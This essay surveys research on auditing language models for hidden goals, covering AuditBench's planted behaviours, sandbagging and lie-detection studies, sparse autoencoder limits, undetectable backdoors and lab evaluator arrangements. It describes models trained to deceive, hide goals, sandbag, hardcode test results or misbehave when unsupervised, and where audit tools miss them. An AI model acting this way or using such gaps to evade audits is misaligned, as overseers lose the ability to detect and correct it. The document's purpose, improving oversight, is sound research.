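Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and an auditing agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that investigates them by itself. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

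The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on 40,000 made-up documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for one copy and a stronger one for another.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

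| What the agent could use | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The first three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
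| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and returns all the results. Without it, these ways of prompting were no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use a model's internals did worse than the three best methods. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with the weaker training against admitting it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

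How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which combined documents with the weaker training, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which combined conversations with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group better resembles the frontier models that auditors will face, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

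These success rates are not quite detection probabilities. The agent always submits ten guesses, so it never returns a null result, and none of the 56 models is clean, so the test can't measure false alarms. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which, if any, was right. If the rates were true values of d and there were no false alarms, a null result would lower a 10% probability of a hidden goal to 4.5% with the best tool, but only to 8.0% at the average rate for the hardest group.

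### Why good tools helped the agent so little

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They either gave a tool's output to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour, or asked a language-model judge that had been told the behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

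Sometimes the agent did not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have the model continue plain text, it never did so. Other tools distracted it. For example, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. With summaries of automated test conversations, the agent recognised the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 when it could only chat, but it recognised the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

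The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, security firms had copies of the Flame malware for about two years before anyone recognised them.

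A tool can make a large difference when the agent follows up on its output. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on a model from the easiest group. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a model that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Two of the prompting tools with a helper reached 15 without looking at the model's internals. A d measured for a tool by itself is therefore a poor guide to an audit's d, which also depends on who uses the tool.

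### Planted goals that may not be there

An auditor cannot fairly be blamed for missing a goal that training failed to plant. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to try a new auditing method on smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. They first checked whether each model showed its planted behaviour, using criteria they had fixed in advance.

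- On prompts that should bring out the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time.
- It also had to show it more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to be above 20 percentage points.

Only seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included models that should have favoured Russia, flattered users or promoted themselves.

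A model that fails the check may still have the behaviour. The behaviour may be too subtle for the test, or the unmodified model may flatter people nearly as much. But an auditor's misses on such models are hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor finds the planted behaviour in five of the 13 models, all among the seven that passed. Her d is 38% if all 13 count and 71% if only the seven do. The problem may be smaller for the 56 Llama models, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama.

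Kane and colleagues have a promising new method, which trains a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden circumstances should learn to show it everywhere faster than a model that does not. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B.

They also made five models that misbehave only when they appear to be unsupervised, with a clean counterpart for each. Ten prompting attacks drew signs of the behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates, so for those attacks d was about equal to f. The training method distinguished the misbehaving model from its clean counterpart in all five pairs. However, the auditor has to know which behaviour to look for, and the researchers have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

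A model can also show its planted behaviour without having anything like a goal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model may have learned only to give certain answers to certain questions, so a probe would have no hidden belief to detect. A real hidden goal might then be easier to find in the activations than a planted one. It might also be harder, because the narrow training used to plant goals tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a d measured on planted goals could be too high or too low.

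### Models that deliberately underperform

Auditors may also want to know whether a model is sandbagging, meaning that it does worse on tests than it could. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform in some conditions and another team try to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues add that access to the models' outputs alone was not enough.

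Cooney and colleagues later asked five models from this exercise 11 yes-or-no questions, including whether the model was trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. All five answered yes to that question, but so did the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, from which Taylor and colleagues had made them. As far as this small test can show, d and f are equal for that question, so the answer is no evidence either way.

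### False alarms

Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted goal, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and its training. In four of its answers, it said it had hidden goals. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret objective. A version of the model with a planted goal gave the same two answers. An auditor who treated any admission as evidence of a planted goal would have wrongly flagged the ordinary model.

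How often an audit raises a false alarm depends on the model. For four of the AuditBench behaviours, 17.5% to 20% of ordinary Llama's answers were false admissions of a behaviour that nobody had trained into it. For two ordinary Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. On the 11 questions about underperforming, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false admissions, while three other ordinary models, one from Google and two from OpenAI, gave none.

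It also depends on the behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured both d and f for a method that starts by training a fresh copy of the ordinary model to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday questions. The suspect models came from AuditBench, had learned their behaviour from documents, and had received the weaker training against admitting it.

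The suspect models admitted the behaviour in about 4%, 7% and 22% of their answers under three sets of instructions. The copies' highest admission rates during training averaged 16%, 40% and 65%. The copies seem to have learned the behaviour faster than they learned to deny it. The increase in admissions was much smaller when the copy came from a different base model or the suspect had received the stronger training.

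Prasanna and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on a clean model. Under the most insistent instructions, the copy falsely admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours in at most 1.5% of its answers. For the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, the rate reached 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, the copy often gave one about keeping users engaged or promoting its maker.

Suppose 10% of suspects have a given behaviour and an auditor looks at one answer from the copy. With d = 65% and f = 1.5%, an admission is correct 83% of the time. For emotional attachment, d was 100% at its peak, meaning copies of the planted model admitted the behaviour in every answer, but f was 16.5%, so an admission is correct only 40% of the time. An auditor choosing among several behaviours should therefore put less trust in an admission of a common-sounding one.

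Lie detectors have the same problem. Cooney and colleagues tested them on 13 models that they had trained to deny things that the models' written reasoning acknowledged. They report balanced accuracy, the average of d and 1 − f, which is 50% when d equals f.

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
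| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

*Median balanced accuracy.*

For the first probe, 52% means that d was only about four percentage points higher than f. The best detector on the trained models was another language model that read the written reasoning. It scored 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

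### What a clean evaluation can prove

Laboratories also test models by giving them harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. She compares two hypotheses: either the model gives harmful answers at a rate u, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate s. If n independent requests produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

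[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]^n

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely beforehand, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07 and lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common harms and hardly any evidence against rare ones. By the rule of three, it puts the failure rate below about 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence.

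Reducing the odds tenfold takes 457 clean requests in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. Kaur argues that existing safety benchmarks are large enough to test for harms that occur about 1% of the time, so she disagrees with critics who call them nearly worthless. For the rarest harms, she thinks laboratories should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The formula also covers other kinds of search if d replaces u and f replaces s, and for a single search it then gives the same result as Bayes' theorem. A null result from a search with d = 90% and f = 10% divides the odds by nine, but if f is 85%, it reduces them by only a third. A method's success rate at drawing harmful answers from models is therefore a poor measure of the method, because it may succeed just as often on safe models.

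The number n is easy to overstate. An auditor who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one search, not 100. Requests from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, AdvBench's 520 requests are equivalent to only about 153 independent ones. If a model behaves differently when it detects an audit, a null result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

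In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a claim that must pass a statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold for how often the model may succeed at a dangerous task, runs n independent trials, counts the successes and tests whether the true success rate is below the threshold. In the usual exact test, the claim passes at 95% confidence if a model whose true success rate equals the threshold would have that few successes, or fewer, at most 5% of the time.

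With a threshold of 1% and no successes, this calculation is the one behind the rule of three and requires 299 trials. If one trial succeeds, the requirement rises to 473. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in ten such claims at once can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which takes 528 trials per capability with no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a test that checks results as they arrive and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

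Both papers assume that the evaluator tests the right tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one of the settings they analyse, the number of tests needed depends on how much the test environments differ.

When auditors examine a model's internals, reading the same weights twice with the same tool adds little, so estimating d requires many models with different planted goals. The rule of three then applies to the goals that the auditors miss. If they found all 14 AuditBench behaviours, d would be above about 80% with 95% confidence. Showing that d is above 99% would take about 300 different planted goals without a miss, and showing that f is below 1% would take a similar number of clean models.

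### What laboratories report

Laboratories publish their safety test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A laboratory can estimate d for a test by running it on a reference model known to have the ability in question. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

Even published counts can be hard to use. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A user receives one response at a time, so she would want to know the rate per response.

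If a laboratory wants to claim that its model has at most a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, the audit's detection probability, d, must be high enough to support that claim. If the probability of a hidden goal was 10% before the audit and there are no false alarms, d must be at least 53%. The agent's best overall success rate on AuditBench, 58%, would be just enough if it could be read as a detection probability, but the 22.2% average on the hardest models would not. If the probability was 50% before the audit, d must be about 95%, which none of AuditBench's tools reached on average for any group of models.

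## Testing and tool-checking methods applied to a model's internals

Auditors who want a higher detection probability can borrow from software testers, malware researchers and nuclear inspectors, who have methods for improving a search or at least measuring how good it is. Researchers have tried several of these methods on neural networks. Each one relies on some property of programs, compilers or plutonium that a network may not have.

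### Coverage of neurons and features

Structural coverage is informative only if different inputs run different parts of a program. A neural network's code does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, and what the network has learned is in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested.

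They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the numbers it receives. The single input that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore alters ordinary inputs so that they activate more neurons and also make separately trained networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One self-driving network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, when shown a slightly darker copy. Because DeepXplore does both things at once, these results do not show how much activating more neurons helped to find the errors.

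Other researchers added finer measures, including a version of MC/DC for networks that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates. The evidence that coverage finds defects is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no sign that networks whose tests covered more neurons resisted small changes to their inputs better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and measured their coverage with an MC/DC-like criterion. Sets with more coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network (correlation −0.54).

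Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, found no correlation between coverage and faults on natural images. A measure of image diversity, which ignores the network's internals, did much better. They explain that software testers assume inputs that run the same code will either all pass or all fail. Adversarial inputs break this assumption, because a tiny change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

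Some evidence favours coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an earlier finding that coverage-driven testing uncovers fewer defects than methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. But they found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had uncovered. The two methods may therefore find different defects.

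Most of this work concerned image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the criteria mostly responded to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). The criteria were better at measuring how varied a test set was, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations.

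Neuron coverage can also miss hidden goals. In aircraft software, code that the tests never ran can turn out to be a function that nobody asked for, but a hidden goal may not have any neurons of its own. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so ordinary conversations could activate every neuron that the goal uses without producing the combination that triggers it. The tests could then reach 100% neuron coverage with no chance of detecting the goal.

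Sparse autoencoder features may be better units to count. *Less is Enough* (2026) treats a feature as covered if an example in a data set activates it above a threshold, and lists the missing features. An auditor could likewise list the features that none of her test conversations activated and write prompts that activate them. This would resemble the aviation rule that developers must explain any code their tests did not run.

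*Less is Enough* calls its measure exact, but only in the sense that it correctly counts the autoencoder's own features. The measure doesn't show whether the autoencoder has found all the model's features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that autoencoders must be very large to recover all the relevant features, and they trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

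### Does the unexplained remainder resemble MUF?

Researchers can measure how much of a model's activity an autoencoder accounts for. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations from its features, and they compare the result with the original:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the mean. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also reports loss recovered, which is how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the rebuilt activations are put back into it. An autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

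The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild resembles material unaccounted for (MUF), because both are the difference between what is there and what has been accounted for. But plutonium does not appear or vanish, apart from slow decay, so a plant that has lost nothing and measures perfectly has a MUF of zero, and a MUF far from zero needs an explanation. No similar principle determines how large the autoencoder's error should be in a model without a hidden goal. The rebuilt activations and the error always add up to the original activations, but only because researchers define the error as the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.

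Each layer of a typical language model adds its output to a running total, so the final total is exactly the sum of the starting values and every layer's contribution. But this sum accounts only for numbers. Training can give a model a new goal without removing anything else, so checking that the total balances would not reveal the new goal.

Auditors also have no equivalent of the significant quantity, because nobody knows how much variance it takes to represent a goal. Suppose a feature is active on one word in 10,000 and accounts for half the variance on those words. An autoencoder that misses it loses only about 0.005 percentage points of explained variance. By comparison, the 8 kg of plutonium that annual accounts at Rokkasho would usually miss is about 0.1% of a year's throughput.

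In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but this good score was misleading. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A hidden goal with a rare trigger would probably depend on rare features, which these autoencoders mostly missed.

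The errors are not random either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) shows that a simple linear formula can predict about half of the error, and more than 90% of its size, from the original activations. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same text as smaller ones, which makes them a poor check on the smaller ones. Similarly, a more careful stocktaking at the Tokai fuel plant would still have missed powder inside the gloveboxes if nobody had opened them.

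Auditors may learn more from what the unexplained remainder contains than from its size. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared set of features on four models and used it to account for the activations of a fifth. The features left 59% of the variance unexplained when the fifth model was Mistral and 73% when it was Qwen, compared with 31% to 53% for the models they were trained on. More than half the variance was therefore unexplained in both fifth models, even though nobody had planted anything in them.

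They then planted three odd goals in the two models, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, and trained a second autoencoder on only the remainder. A feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs. Two conventional methods, which they tried only on Mistral, did not rank it first. If the runs were independent, six successes put the detection probability d above about 61% with 95% confidence. But the runs involved only two base models and conspicuous goals. The method would also miss a goal that all the models shared, because the shared features would already account for it.

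### Are planted goals as easy to find as natural ones?

Like Mills's seeded faults, planted goals give a fair estimate of d only if real goals are about as easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that planted goals are often easier to find. It compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with the originals. The differences in activations revealed the purpose of the finetuning, even on unrelated text. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training, so the paper calls them artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

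In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models from the OLMo and Gemma families. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they reran a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into the data. They also made "student" models, which learned the quirk from the answers of a model that already had it.

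They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model got its quirk | Success rate of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into OLMo's original training | 10.8% |
| Student, average of all teachers | 16.3% |
| Student of a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
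| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

If these rates were detection probabilities with no false alarms, a null result would lower the probability of a quirk from 10% to 6.1% at the first row's rate, but only to 9.5% at the last row's. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

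Planting a goal can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. The models' chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. In another set of 19 models, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both the models' ability and the lens's success.

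The most direct test of a method is to try it on behaviour that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with their method, which trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. Another team's large search for revealing prompts had found that one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but had found no prompts that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the model's parameters on each behaviour. For the false claims about code, the model reached 64% of the score it got when they trained all the parameters. For the other two behaviours, it reached 0%.

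A Gemma model that expresses distress after several rounds of conversation gave a similar result. Training 5% of the parameters was enough to bring out the distress, but at least 25% had to be trained for the model to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

This is encouraging, because the method had also worked on planted behaviours. But these are only two natural cases, and the researchers knew about both behaviours beforehand. A tendency to overclaim is also not a goal the model hides. Until somebody finds natural hidden goals for comparison, auditors who report a d from planted ones should state how they planted them and give the result for the hardest planting method as well as the average.

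### Checking the tools

Researchers can check an interpretability tool on cases where they already know the right answer, as Santhanam and colleagues did with coverage tools. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data provides such cases. Researchers can also repeat a measurement, or run a tool on something that contains nothing for it to find.

Repeating a measurement means training several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for part of Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. If two such autoencoders were treated like two code reviewers in a capture-recapture estimate, the overlap would imply a total of about 437,000 features, of which the two together had found about half.

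That estimate assumes that each feature is a distinct thing waiting to be found, which may be wrong. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Most features nearly always reappeared, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features often concerned word fragments, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. As a group, though, they occupied nearly the same region of the activations every time. The autoencoders seem to have divided that region into different features.

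An auditor can put more trust in a feature that turns up in several autoencoders. But if one autoencoder has no feature for a goal, the missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the goal, because another training run of the autoencoder might have produced it.

Tools have done worse when tested where there is nothing to find. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose key parts they kept at or near random values, so those parts could learn little or nothing.

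| Measure | Fully trained | Random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How precisely single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Using features to make targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, training autoencoders on models that had random weights and had learned nothing. In many settings, another language model could describe the resulting features about as well as it could describe features from a trained model. But the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

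A high score on these measures is therefore very little evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Autoencoders can still help in audits, since some of the auditors in Marks and colleagues' exercise used them to find the planted goal. But researchers have to measure the success of the whole audit, including on clean models, because they cannot infer it from the tools' quality scores. Szablewski and colleagues took a similar approach, using each model's scores for quirks it did not have as a baseline. The activation oracles almost never gave false alarms, but many of the logit lens's apparent successes were no better than this baseline.

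The software around a tool can also fail. *Auditing the Audit* describes tests that were supposed to alter a model's input but left it unchanged without any warning. An auditor who then sees no change in the answers may report that the model is robust. Planting a case that the test should flag would expose this kind of failure. The paper also checked five safety benchmarks on two models against six requirements, and none of the ten results qualified as confirmatory.

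### Why there is no diverse double-compiling for models

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check an executable against source code that a person can read. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and data. People can read the data, but it does not specify what the model will do. For example, training could give an ordinary chatbot the goal of producing whatever answers the reward model scores highly, even though nobody wrote that instruction into its training.

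The second compiler has no equivalent either. A different training program, or even the same one with the data in another order, produces different weights, so the auditor cannot check the original by comparing the two bit for bit. If she could reproduce every random choice and rounding error, she might get identical weights, which would be a reproducible build. This would show that nobody had altered the weights after training, but the rebuilt model would still have any goal that training had created.

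A model can be partly rebuilt when its developers publish everything. OLMo's developers do, so Szablewski and colleagues could rerun one stage of its training. They also trained one quirk into models with the data in three different orders, and the models' behaviour and the tools' results hardly changed. An auditor could therefore check whether a rebuilt model behaves like the original, but this comparison can miss the rare behaviour she is looking for.

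Rebuilding a model can also copy the problem. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, student models acquired quirks by training on answers from a model of a different family. If a developer's training data include answers from a model with a hidden quirk, the rebuilt model may acquire that quirk, just as a compiler with clean source code is compromised when a tampered compiler compiles it.

DeepXplore compares separately trained networks, so it needs no source of correct answers. If one network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one is wrong. But networks that learned the same mistake from similar data will agree, and the comparison will miss it.

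### Do different views of a model fail together?

An auditor can apply cross-view detection to a model by comparing its behaviour, stated goals, activations and training data.

| View | What the auditor needs | Why it might miss a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Access to the model's answers | No test triggers the goal |
| Self-report | The same, or permission to train the model further | The model has learned to deny the goal, or cannot describe it |
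| Activations | The weights | The tool has no feature for the goal, or the goal is inactive during the test |
| Training data | The developer's records | The records are incomplete, or the goal came from the reward process |

Comparing a model's answers with its internals is harder than GhostBuster's comparison of two file lists, because someone has to interpret any difference. For example, a model's answer that it has no hidden goal does not contradict an autoencoder feature for flattery, because a model can represent flattery without pursuing it.

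Some of these methods may complement each other. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) teaches models to report their hidden objectives. Its method needs no access to activations or training data and can be combined with other audits. The model's answer can also reveal what the objective is, whereas a probe can only give a yes or no. Kane and colleagues likewise present their method as a different kind of evidence, and it distinguished pairs of models that prompting could not.

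But there is evidence that the views share weaknesses. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, the quirks worked into OLMo's original training were among the hardest to find for both activation oracles and steering, although the logit lens had less trouble with the Italian food quirk. Two of their four tools, the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens, perform the same calculation in a model's last layer, so their agreement there adds no evidence.

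Damage to a model may make both interviews with it and readings of its activations less useful. One of the car-buying models that Wang and colleagues examined had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no reason when they asked for one. In another pair of models that showed their quirk equally often, the more damaged one repeated itself in ordinary chat, and the logit lens produced fewer words related to the quirk. Training a model to deny its goal could have a similar effect, since AuditBench's tools for reading internals stopped helping on the models with stronger training of this kind.

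Researchers could measure this overlap by testing two methods on the same planted goals and counting how many both miss. Suppose each misses 50 of 100 goals. If they fail independently, both will miss about 25, and a 10% probability of a hidden goal falls to 2.7% when neither method finds anything. If instead they miss 45 of the same goals, the probability falls only to 4.8%. I know of no published count like this for all four views.

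The training data are probably the most independent view of a model, because they exist before the model does and it cannot change them. Outsiders can get them less often than any other view, and auditors have to rely on the developer's declaration that they are complete. Even complete records and the weights would not always be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some planted backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test.

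## Inspection rules applied to AI developers

An auditor who wants a model's training data has to trust the developer to hand over all of it. Arms inspectors depend on the inspected party in the same way, so they have rules about what it must declare, where they may go and what they may conclude. In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them, under rules the companies largely set themselves.

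### What the companies have agreed to

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside its laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

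Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

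OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers one training run |
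| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work comes closest to an audit of a model's internals, but it is the least independent of the four. The blogger thezvi likens it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. He welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal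 messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

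### Declarations

A useful declaration would list every large training run, with the data and computing power it used, and every version of the model that staff or other models worked with. It would also name any models whose answers went into the training data, since a model can pick up a quirk from another model's answers.

Internal versions matter because problems can start before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to look at the whole process, which is that an attack on the training data can leave no perceptible sign in the finished model.

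Hardly anybody can check a developer's declaration of how much computation it used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities, and it places extra duties on the developer. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to verify them. A declaration is most useful to an inspector who can compare it with evidence that did not come from the declarer, as the IAEA does with trade records and satellite images.

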